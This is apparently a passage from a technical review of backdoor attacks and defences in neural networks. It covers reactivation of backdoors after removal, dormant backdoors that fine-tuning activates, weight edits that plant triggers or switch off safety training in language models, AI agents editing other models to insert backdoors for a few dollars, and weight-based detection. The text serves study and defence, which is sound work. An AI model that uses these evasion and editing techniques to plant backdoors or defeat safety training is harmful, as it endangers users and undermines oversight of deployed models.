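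The evidence for resistance to removal is experimental. The backdoor withstood Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and two defences that disturb image patches before a transformer processes them, but it was not tested against ANP, I-BAU or FT-SAM. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier weight edits, including DFBA and the handcrafted backdoors, describing their guarantees as heuristic or tied to particular named defences. Stronger guarantees, against every efficient detector, rest on cryptographic assumptions.

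### Backdoors that return after removal

Zhu and colleagues asked whether a network with a low attack success rate after a defence has lost its backdoor. They devised the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares the backdoored network, the same network after a defence, and a clean network.

They first find the neurons in A whose output changes most when the trigger is added to an image. They then run triggered images through all three networks and compare the responses of those neurons, layer by layer, using a standard similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. If S_DA is the similarity between the defended and the backdoored network in one layer, and S_CA the similarity between the clean and the backdoored one, the coefficient is the average over all layers of

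(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_AA is the similarity of the backdoored network to itself, which is 1. Suppose that in one layer the clean network scores 0.4 and the defended one 0.85. The result is (0.85 - 0.4) / (1 - 0.4) = 0.75, so the defended network is three quarters of the way from clean to backdoored. A defender can't calculate this, because it requires the real trigger and a clean version of the network.

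The coefficient stayed well above zero for every defence, even when the trigger had almost stopped working. It was relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, and notably high for FST, a form of fine-tuning that resets the final layer and pushes it away from its old weights. FST seems to disconnect the backdoor neurons from the output but leave them intact.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to reactivate the backdoors by slightly altering the original trigger, changing no pixel by more than 5 per cent of the full brightness range. They tested attackers who could read the defended network's weights and attackers who could only submit images and see the scores. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over seven attacks on a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10. The last row gives results for the same procedure on clean networks.

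| Network | Original trigger | Altered trigger, attacker reads weights | Altered trigger, attacker only submits images |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Neural Cleanse repair | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| After I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| After FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| After SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| After FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| Never backdoored | not applicable | 85.0 | 57.0 |

Most of FT-SAM's jump from 4.4 to 96.0 per cent comes from ordinary adversarial examples, which need no backdoor, since a clean network was fooled 85 per cent of the time (last row). When the attacker could only submit images, networks repaired with SAU or FST were on average slightly harder to fool than clean ones. Networks repaired with I-BAU were on average no easier to fool than clean ones even when the attacker could read the weights, though one attack that succeeded only 22 per cent of the time pulls that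 average down.

The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet. When the attacker could read the weights, the altered triggers worked 71 per cent of the time on defended networks and 40 per cent on clean ones. Averaged over four combinations of network and images, the figures were 79 and 62 per cent. The defended networks were therefore more vulnerable than clean ones, but by much less than the headline numbers suggest.

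Zhu and colleagues also report that, for most attacks, backdoors were easier to reactivate in networks with a higher coefficient. That relation doesn't always hold between defences. FT-SAM had a low coefficient and FST a high one, yet reactivation succeeded about 96 per cent of the time against both. The coefficient measures similarity in how neurons respond, which need not mean that the response still affects the network's output.

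Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, offer better-controlled evidence. They retrained both defended and clean networks for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the false label. The clean networks hardly learned the backdoor, but networks treated with ANP or FST relearned it, with average success rates of about 82 per cent for ANP and 85 per cent for FST. Some of the backdoor must have survived these defences for the networks to relearn it so fast.

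An attacker can't usually retrain a network that someone else has already repaired, so retraining is mainly a way to measure what a defence leaves behind. Min and colleagues also built an attack that alters only the input. It raised success rates on defended networks by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on clean ones. They designed the alterations to spare clean networks, which makes it more likely that the alterations exploit remnants of the backdoor. When the attacker had prepared for a different defence from the one in use, the average success rate was 32 per cent.

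For comparison, Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, which only someone who knew the trigger could do. After the retraining test, the backdoor in these networks still worked only about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. To see why, they blended the backdoored weights W₀ with the repaired weights W₁:

W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

After ordinary defences, the trigger began to work again, more than 20 per cent of the time, once backdoored weights made up over half of the blend. After the ideal repair, its success rate stayed low until they made up over 80 per cent. Ordinary defences had left the network's weights too close to the backdoored ones.

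Their own defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), is meant to move the weights further from those of the backdoored network. At each step, it temporarily shifts the weights back towards the backdoored network, calculates how to correct the remaining errors from there, and applies that correction to the unshifted weights. On a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.2 per cent after PAM and 4.6 per cent after the retraining test, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6 to 92.7 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining raised the average attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, and the rate for one attack to 14.3 per cent.

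PAM's results on CIFAR-10 used different step sizes for different attacks. A real defender doesn't know which attack was used, although Min and colleagues suggest choosing the step size by watching clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested PAM on a vision transformer and found that it resisted reactivation for some standard attacks but not others, including Narcissus. That paper's own method, BI-BAU, was the only one to pass under adaptive attacks.

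Min and colleagues studied only poisoned backdoors, and Zhu and colleagues studied only backdoors that came from training. PAM in particular may not work on edited weights, because it gets its substitute triggers from BTI-DBF, a trigger-reconstruction method that left DFBA working 100 per cent of the time.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

In all these studies, the backdoor already works when the victim receives the network, and the defender then tries to weaken it. The backdoor in *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the published network on clean data. BadBone's backdoor also stays inactive until the user adapts the network.

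*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes an earlier version of this idea. The attack trains a backdoor into a network and then suppresses it, relying on the tendency of networks to recover suppressed behaviour during later training. Until then, even a defender who knew the trigger and tried it might see no sign of the backdoor. Earlier attacks of this kind generally required data similar to the victim's, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the victim's data nor the task.

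In this attack, the attacker simulates fine-tuning on public photographs and adjusts the network's starting weights so that the backdoor works after the simulated fine-tuning but not before. The attacker also keeps the published network's answers close to those of a clean one. The attack depends on fine-tuning moving the weights in broadly similar ways whatever the task. Because the attacker uses training to change the weights, this is not a weight-edited backdoor.

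The researchers used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and prepared the attack using only ImageNet photographs. To simulate a victim, they then fine-tuned the network on one of five other collections. The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Victim's images | Dormant Backdoor | BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 0.1, 99.2 | 91.2, 4.5 |
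| Flowers | 0.1, 99.2 | 99.5, 20.6 |
| Food | 0.6, 99.6 | 99.8, 40.2 |
| Pets | 0.1, 99.6 | 99.4, 57.0 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 0.2, 99.7 | 97.9, 63.6 |

Fine-tuning weakened the ordinary backdoor in every case and activated the dormant one. Accuracy on clean images was never more than 1.8 percentage points below a clean network's. On Caltech101, the success rate stayed at or above 94 per cent across different network sizes, fine-tuning methods, learning rates and training lengths, and it was 96.5 per cent when the victim retrained every weight.

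Seven defences, including Neural Cleanse, caught BadNets but missed the backdoor in the published network. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that these defences look for a backdoor that is already active. This one is inactive until fine-tuning, so a user who inspects the adapted network again might find it. The attack may also depend on the victim's images resembling the attacker's. All five collections contain everyday photographs, as ImageNet does, and a hospital that adapted the network to X-rays might get a different result.

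### What a low attack success rate shows

A low attack success rate after a defence shows only that one trigger, in the form tested, no longer works on the test images. A slightly altered trigger might still work, or a little retraining might bring the backdoor back. If the rate was low before any defence, the backdoor may not be active yet. The results of Zhu and colleagues show that reactivation tests are more informative, provided the researchers run the same test on a clean network.

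The attack success rate also doesn't measure the damage a defence does. It will be low for a network that no longer recognises anything, because such a network rarely chooses the target class. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, two defences suppressed Narcissus by reducing clean accuracy to below 10 per cent. Researchers therefore report clean accuracy too, but because it is an average, it can hide large losses on some inputs.

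Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, describe a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut the attack success rate to 0.05 per cent and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which gains in other classes can easily offset. The damaged classes varied between repairs and were not always the attacker's target, so an owner would have to compare accuracy on every class before and after the repair.

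Published results may also overstate how well defences work, because the clean images given to the defender usually come from the same collection as the training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that removal became much less effective when they did not. Someone who downloads a public model often has only images from other sources.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

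FT-SAM's results show why defences need testing against adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, it held the success rates of 12 existing attacks to 24 per cent or less. Grond, whose designers had studied how such defences work, still succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The 12 earlier attacks had not been prepared for this kind of defence, but a real attacker can read the same papers as the defender and test a backdoor against the published code before releasing a network.

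When researchers fail to break their own defence with an adaptive attack, the defence may be strong or they may not have tried the right attack, so BI-BAU's success under adaptive attacks needs confirmation from people with no stake in it. Defences also need testing against simple attacks, since Abad and colleagues found that one recent defence left the simple BadNets backdoor working 93.8 per cent of the time in one of their settings.

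About 58 per cent of the 183 papers reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67 per cent) than at AI conferences (55 per cent). The review's introduction says researchers almost never test against one, which its own figures contradict. The choice of datasets was clearly poor, however. Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent on the full ImageNet collection with its 1,000 classes.

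Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences and five attacks, none of which edits weights. On the full ImageNet collection, almost every defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the network. Metasift was the exception, keeping attack success at or below 1 per cent and clean accuracy between about 66 and 80 per cent. It sifts the training data before training starts, so it offers no protection against someone who edits the finished weights.

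## Does weight editing work on language models?

Weight editing works on language models with up to about 30 billion weights, though it works less well on some models than on others. The methods grew out of harmless research on correcting facts in a model. Early backdoors made with them were much more reliable for short outputs than for long ones. In November 2026 several groups reported edits that needed only a handful of neurons, or that another AI system made on request for a few dollars.

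### A fact as an entry in a store

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat part of the feed-forward layer as a store of associations. The first half of the layer produces a key k, a list of numbers that depends on what the text is about. The second half, a grid of weights W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk. After the words "Space Needle", the value helps later blocks predict that the tower is in Seattle.

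Researchers located factual associations in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, by disrupting its internal states and then restoring some of them. Adding noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward layer's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

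To change a fact, Meng and colleagues calculate a new grid W′ that returns a new value v* for one key k*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) dᵀ / (dᵀk*), where d = C⁻¹k*

For any key k, the layer's output then changes by (v* − Wk*) times the fraction dᵀk / dᵀk*. The fraction is 1 for k*, so the layer returns exactly v*. For every other key, the fraction should be as close to 0 as possible. C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and tilts d away from them.

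Suppose that keys have only two numbers, and that the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Golden Gate Bridge has the key (0.6, 0.8). If d were the Space Needle's key, the fraction for the bridge would be 0.6, so an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris would also move the bridge more than halfway there. With only these two keys stored, the formula gives d = (1, −0.75). Its product with the bridge's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the bridge stays in San Francisco. A real layer holds far more associations than its keys have numbers, so the method can keep such side effects small but can't eliminate them.

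Every row of the added grid is a multiple of the same list d, so the change is rank-one. It can alter all 4 million weights in a 1,000 by 4,000 grid, but 5,000 numbers describe it completely.

In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 22.2 per cent before editing. Huynh and Hardouin used this method, known as ROME, to give PoisonGPT its false answer. But according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), even a corrected version of ROME slowly lowers a model's scores on other tasks as edits accumulate. This is a bigger problem for people who want to keep a model up to date than for an attacker, who may need only one change.

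### From a false fact to a backdoor

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the relevant question. But a backdoor has to stay hidden until the trigger appears, and then work whatever the rest of the text is about. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat inserting such a backdoor as a model-editing problem. The main difficulty is that the surrounding words change the trigger's key, so a single association is not enough, and BadEdit writes several associations taken from a small set of examples.

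BadEdit needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and it reached success rates close to 100 per cent with little effect on other tasks. For comparison, Li, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning it on poisoned film reviews. The backdoor worked 73.7 per cent of the time with 15 reviews and 99.4 per cent with all 67,349, but training on the full set took 2.2 hours. In both cases the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by a quarter or more.

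The backdoors' success rate also stayed close to 100 per cent after users had fine-tuned the model on instructions or on a particular task. Li, Li and colleagues chose triggers that rarely occur in ordinary text, partly because fine-tuning on clean text then does little to change the associations that the trigger uses, much as it leaves silent neurons unchanged in an image network.

These results come from tasks with short answers, such as labelling a review or judging a claim, and may not carry over to newer models. When Li, Liu and colleagues ran attacks from different papers under the same conditions in 2026, weight edits that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. How well an attack worked depended heavily on the model but did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

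### Why edits failed in longer answers

Some later attackers wanted the trigger to switch off a model's safety training, so that the model would answer harmful requests it normally refuses. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier edits of this kind often failed after the first few words. The edits made the model begin by agreeing but left its safety training intact, so it would promise to help and then give harmless advice or refuse.

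Yin and colleagues measured this with a fallback rate. They counted the answers that opened with agreement and subtracted those that a grading scheme judged harmful. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model with 7 billion weights, on four collections of harmful requests. Each cell shows the success rate with the trigger present, then the fallback rate, in per cent. JailbreakEdit and DualEdit are earlier weight-editing attacks, and SteerEdit is the researchers' own.

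| Method | StrongREJECT | Misuse | DNA | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0, 10.8 | 5.7, 19.2 | 12.5, 12.1 | 27.9, 13.8 |
| ROME | 10.3, 35.2 | 64.2, 22.1 | 50.6, 26.4 | 67.9, 18.3 |
| JailbreakEdit | 38.5, 42.6 | 58.1, 31.5 | 52.5, 35.7 | 68.0, 26.8 |
| DualEdit | 60.1, 29.9 | 76.4, 21.0 | 50.4, 49.6 | 80.5, 19.5 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 41.0, 19.2 | 71.1, 21.8 | 28.7, 28.4 | 54.5, 22.1 |
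| SteerEdit | 60.0, 13.6 | 80.4, 15.6 | 80.1, 18.1 | 85.4, 13.1 |

On the DNA requests, every answer from the DualEdit model began by agreeing, but only half were harmful. A tester who checked only the first words would have put the attack's success rate at 100 per cent instead of 50.

SteerEdit acts on the model's internal tendency to refuse rather than on the opening words of its answers. Its fallback rates were 13 to 18 per cent, about as low as the measure can go, since the unedited model scored 11 to 19. On StrongREJECT, though, it succeeded no more often than DualEdit, because fewer of its answers opened with agreement. It used 10,000 ordinary prompts and 256 harmful ones, more data than BadEdit.

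Fallback was worse on some models than on others. On the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME's fallback rate was 8 to 17 per cent, while JailbreakEdit's was still 24 to 43 per cent.

### Lazarus

An attacker may not need a long answer if the model runs as an agent, meaning that software carries out the commands it writes. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested Lazarus, an attack on agents that changes a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer so that the model writes one fixed piece of text when the trigger appears. The attacker must be able to run the model and overwrite its weights, but does not need to control the agent software or the victim's instructions. In the main tests, the text was a harmless marker.

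Like Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attack, Lazarus uses neurons that the model can spare. Zeng and colleagues found many such neurons. When they silenced 128 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of two models, one of which has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after stayed below 0.001. A KL divergence of 0 means that two sets of probabilities are identical.

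This makes it possible to limit how visible the edit is. Let κ be the average KL divergence caused by silencing the chosen neurons on a set of ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues proved that, if the model's internal states separate triggered inputs clearly enough from ordinary ones, suitable weights exist that produce the attacker's text and shift the next-token probabilities on those ordinary inputs by no more than

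√(κ/2) + ε

on average, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. For κ = 0.001, the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the set, so it does not rule out odd behaviour on others.

The table shows the measured results for two models. Each example is a recorded session, with or without the trigger.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used | Success (%) |
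|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 |

The paper's summary describes Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, as "equally vulnerable", but these figures don't support that for Qwen. On sessions from the same tasks as its training examples, the Qwen edit succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. Much of the drop to 83.7 per cent therefore seems to come from tasks and agent software that the edit wasn't fitted to.

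The researchers gave the model a recorded session up to the trigger. For each token of the attacker's text, they supplied the correct earlier tokens and checked whether the model ranked the correct next token first. They counted a success only if it did so for every token, so a model that always writes its top choice would produce the whole text from that point. But the test doesn't show whether a live agent would reach that point, or whether its software would accept and run the command.

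Zeng and colleagues let the 8-billion-weight model write freely for up to two steps, and it produced the text 98.7 to 98.9 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. For one of the two kinds of trigger, it also produced the text in about three of 2,169 sessions without the trigger (0.14 per cent), which never happened in the recorded sessions.

The edit also worked unevenly across agent programs, which expect commands in different formats. The researchers tried to make one edit of the Qwen model work across formats by changing 60 neurons. It succeeded 26 and 75 per cent of the time on two programs represented in the training, and 40 per cent on one that was not. In most failures on the program with the lowest rate, the model produced the right command but made a mistake in the formatting around it.

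Ordinary performance fell slightly. On two sets of competition math problems, the edited versions of the Qwen model scored between 0 and 4.2 percentage points lower than the original. On 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. An owner without the original's score would also have nothing to compare the edited model's score with.

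The figures above come from a version of Lazarus that combines a calculated edit with a short round of training on only the chosen neurons. Without that training, the edits usually disturbed ordinary predictions far more. In one test on the smaller model, the KL divergence was 2.8, against 0.002 with training. Training alone, starting from the neurons' original weights, still gave success rates of 78 to 98 per cent on new tasks. So the evidence shows how few neurons a backdoor needs more clearly than it shows whether an attacker can do without training.

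### Having one model rewrite another

According to Zeng and colleagues, the idea behind Lazarus came from the coding agent Claude Code, which found in February 2026 that an attacker could edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them together. People then spent months turning this into a tested method.

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights, decides what to change and writes the new values. Takehi and colleagues introduced the technique in November 2026. As described by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, they repaired a small language model that got stuck in loops while reasoning, by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. Within weeks, three groups had tried the same approach for backdoors.

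Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave their editors the least help. The editors received the weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor, but no examples of the task, and they could not run the target network. The study tried five editors on three targets: a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a language model with half a billion weights that sorted news articles into four categories. The table gives attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent, for the last two targets. Before editing, clean accuracy was 92.0 per cent on the photographs and 94.8 per cent on the news articles.

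| Editor | Digits, attack success | Photographs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100, 90.5 | 100, 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100, 83.5 | 0.9, 94.5 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 100, 85.8 | 0.9, 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100, 69.5 | 3.5, 75.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 | 1.3, 91.6 | 1.0, 94.8 |

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. It changed six weights in the digit network, 0.75 per cent of the weights in the ResNet and 0.02 per cent in the language model. On the photographs it did about as well as poisoning, which reached 94.6 per cent attack success and 90.7 per cent clean accuracy.

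The digit network was probably an easy target. The trigger was a white square in a corner that is nearly always black in these images, so the weights leading from those pixels have almost no effect on ordinary images. The number of weights changed did not reliably indicate the damage. DeepSeek's edit of the ResNet changed the fewest weights of the four that worked, but it made the network assign 24 per cent of ordinary images from other classes to the target class. Tencent's editor changed 11 million weights in the language model without planting a backdoor.

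Wang, Lu and Li had no complete record of the attempts to produce these models. A 100 per cent success rate means that one edited model responded to every triggered test input. It doesn't show whether a new request to the same editor would succeed.

In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edited vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These editors had much more to work with, since they could run the target model, had sample images, and received scores on a separate set of images they could not see. They also designed the trigger, a barely visible change to the image, to suit the edited weights, as Hong and colleagues had done for deep image networks.

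Three of the five targets decide whether an image is safe to publish. In these the trigger made the model pass an image as safe between 93 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the test images. The other two read text in images, and the trigger made them give a fixed wrong answer 78 to 100 per cent of the time. Performance on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. (On one of the three safety benchmarks the unedited models scored only about 0.5, so an unchanged score there is not much reassurance.)

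The lowest figure came from scanned receipts. The trigger always worked on receipts less than one and a half times as tall as they were wide, but only 55 per cent of the time when the height was two to three times the width. When it failed, the model still gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer instead of the true one. The agents had fitted the edit to one set of images, and it weakened on shapes that were rare in that set.

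Of the three groups, only Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated each test. Their editor was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, set to a low level of reasoning. The targets were three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, which judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The trigger was meant to make them call a positive review negative. The editor worked on each target three times with film reviews and three times with business reviews, for 18 sessions in all. It had several hundred labelled reviews and could test its changes on the target.

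All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor, with an average success rate of 99.2 per cent on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6 per cent on the other kind. If the sessions are treated as independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The other two studies ran only one trial for each pairing of editor and target, and a single success would be consistent with almost any failure rate.

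Liu, Xu and colleagues also checked whether symbols resembling the trigger set off the backdoor. In the first attempts they often did, raising error rates by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst case. After testing and revising, the editor reduced this increase to less than 4 points. But a backdoor fitted to narrow data is more likely to go off by accident. The increase was around 9 to 10 points when the editor had worked with business reviews and the researchers tested the result on film reviews, which are longer and more varied.

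In one session the editor rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights. In the others it usually changed almost every weight in one grid by a small amount. Scores for general abilities fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, although one edit in a middle layer lowered its model's score on mathematics problems by 6 points.

The same DeepSeek model had failed on Wang, Lu and Li's language model. The two attempts differed in target, trigger and access. In the failed attempt, the editor could not see the effects of its changes, while in the 18 sessions it could test a change and correct it. More than a third of its calculations in those sessions failed and had to be redone. Being able to run the target seems to matter at least as much as having the strongest editor.

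### How much skill and money an attacker needs

For a ROME-style edit, a person has to choose the layer, collect statistics on ordinary text and work out the update. In weight-space programming, the AI editor does most of this using few resources.

| Study | Could the editor run the target? | Attack success (%) | Share of weights changed (%) | AI fees per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Lu and Li, GPT-6 Astra only | No | 100 | Under 0.01 to 0.75 | Not reported |
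| Dabholkar and colleagues | Yes | 78 to 100 | 0.0003 to 0.023 | About $10 to $29 |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Yes | 99.2 on average | 0.0005 to about 0.7 in the two edits described in detail | $1.74 on average |

The sessions run by Liu, Xu and colleagues averaged 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The runs on the image-safety models took between 1 and 2.5 hours on a much more powerful card. The fees don't include the cost of the hardware or the researchers' work.

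That work was considerable. Dabholkar and colleagues built a closed workspace with editing tools and a scoring server, and their instructions set out a procedure for the agent to follow, although they write that a backdoor now takes no more than "asking an agent to do it". Liu, Xu and colleagues also supplied purpose-built tools and a test that the edit had to pass, though they gave no hints about where or how to edit. Someone starting from nothing would have to build something similar or have an agent build it. The AI companies' safety filters stopped only one of Dabholkar and colleagues' eight runs, in which Mythos was editing the smallest of the image-safety models.

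Poisoning was already cheap, too. Paxton-Fear had used it to backdoor a language model for less than $100. Weight-space programming saves an attacker some money and the work of preparing a training run, but the attacker still needs a copy of the weights and a way to get the edited version into use.

It is also unclear whether these methods work on larger models or whether the backdoors persist after fine-tuning. The largest model that an AI editor backdoored in these three studies had 4.3 billion weights. Lazarus worked on larger models, but people had developed that method, and it was less reliable on the 27-billion-weight model. The November studies' main tests did not include fine-tuning the edited models, so their backdoors may not persist after it as BadEdit's did.

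Each edit used a particular trigger and, in most cases, produced a fixed result such as a label or a short string. The exception is SteerEdit, a method designed by a person, which changes how the model responds to a whole range of requests. Paxton-Fear's poisoned model wrote insecure code, which takes a different form in every program. None of the AI editors attempted a backdoor of that kind.

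## Can an edited model be found and repaired from its weights?

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can usually find a small edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Without that copy, AI auditors and automatic detectors have caught from about half to all of the edited models in published tests, but some also flag unedited models or cannot rule out an edit in them. Attempts to repair edited models have had mixed results.

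### The traces of a small edit

In the language models that Zeng and colleagues edited for their Lazarus attack, each feed-forward neuron has three lists of weights. The gate list g and the up list u read the layer's input h, and together they determine the neuron's activation:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The neuron then adds a × d to the model's internal state, where d is the neuron's third list, called down. The final layer turns that state into logits.

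To force one particular token, the neuron has to outweigh everything else that influences the next word. This requires large weights, as a short calculation shows. The norm of a list, written ‖g‖, is its length when drawn as an arrow, so the list (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The product g · h can never exceed ‖g‖ × ‖h‖, and SiLU never makes a number larger. If the attacker needs the neuron to add something of size γ, it follows that

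‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ γ / ‖h‖²

An attacker can shrink one of the three lists only by enlarging another. Zeng and colleagues proved a similar limit for a group of neurons with one neuron per token. Using more neurons per token weakens the limit, because with ten the largest product could be a tenth of the size.

An edit can also leave two traces in the direction of a neuron's weights. The final layer holds a list of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit rises when the model's internal state points the same way as that token's list. The down list of a neuron built to write one token therefore tends to point the same way as the token's list. The calculated version of Lazarus also gives each edited neuron identical gate and up lists, and some of that alignment can remain after the short training that follows.

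The cosine measures alignment. It is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For two random lists of 4,000 numbers, it is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so a value of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. But trained weights are not random, and some neurons in unedited models also have large weights or favour one token.

Hong and colleagues hid their edits from a plot of individual weight values, but the edits still leave traces that appear when a defender examines all the weights of one neuron together.

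### Audits without the original model

Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 114 edited and 103 clean language models. Each audit used a fresh session, which received one model's full weights and had up to two hours to inspect and run that model. The auditor had no original model to compare against and no hint about the trigger or where the edit was. The table shows the verdicts as percentages.

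| Auditor | Models audited | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

Astra wrongly flagged only one clean model as edited, but it never labeled any model clean, so an owner could not use it to approve one. Opus 5.5 did label models clean, including 47 that had been edited.

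The 114 edited models cover six combinations of three original models and two kinds of trigger. Each combination has 19 versions, which differ mainly in their training settings. An auditor that can spot one version can probably spot many of the others, so the test is closer to six attacks than to 114.

An earlier trial shows how easily such a test can go wrong. One session of Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a model and recovered the attacker's text, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. A second session, given the unedited model, mistook an attention sink (a position that receives a lot of attention in many normal models) for tampering.

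Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector that calculates five features from a model's last feed-forward layer. They based three on their knowledge of how Lazarus works, and an AI model that had seen the attack's code suggested the other two. They fitted the detector to 151 of the models and tested it on the remaining 66 (35 edited and 31 clean). The table shows the percentage of edited and clean models it flagged using each feature alone and all five together.

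| Feature | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and up lists point the same way | 77.1 | 12.9 |
| Down list points towards one token | 77.1 | 9.7 |
| Down list is unusually large | 71.4 | 16.1 |
| Product of the three norms is unusually large or small | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| All three norms rank near the top or bottom of the layer | 85.7 | 32.3 |
| All five | 91.4 | 9.7 |

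The combined detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 2 and 26 per cent.

The detector would probably score below 91.4 per cent on any other attack. Zeng and colleagues divided the models at random, so the detector was trained on edits to the same neurons of the same original models as those in the test set. It also examines only the last feed-forward layer and the output layer, whereas ROME, for instance, edits a middle layer.

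A different kind of edit in the last layer might also escape detection. The smallest whole-grid edit that Liu and colleagues obtained from their DeepSeek editor changed the grid's norm by only 0.29 per cent. They argue that simple weight statistics would miss such edits, but they did not run a detector.

A calculation supports them. In a grid of 2,000 by 8,000 random numbers, the strongest single pattern has a norm about 3.4 per cent of the whole grid's. An added pattern with a tenth of that norm would be hard to find without the original. The editor's one-neuron edit, by contrast, rewrote all three lists of a neuron in the last layer, which is much closer to what the five-feature detector is designed to detect.

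Dabholkar and colleagues report that their AI auditor, which could read the weights of vision-language models but not run them, flagged every edited model and no clean ones. They don't say how many models the auditor examined, but they list seven edited models made from five originals. If it examined all seven, the true rate of missed edits could still be as high as 35 per cent. If the clean models were the five originals, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

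These edits may also have been easier to find. A signal from an altered image has to pass through the model's image-processing part, then a connecting layer, then the language model. The auditor found unusual weights at several points along this path, including some that favoured the word "Safe" and suppressed "Unsafe". Lazarus changes only one layer, so there are fewer places where an auditor could find an edit.

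### What an alarm is worth when edits are rare

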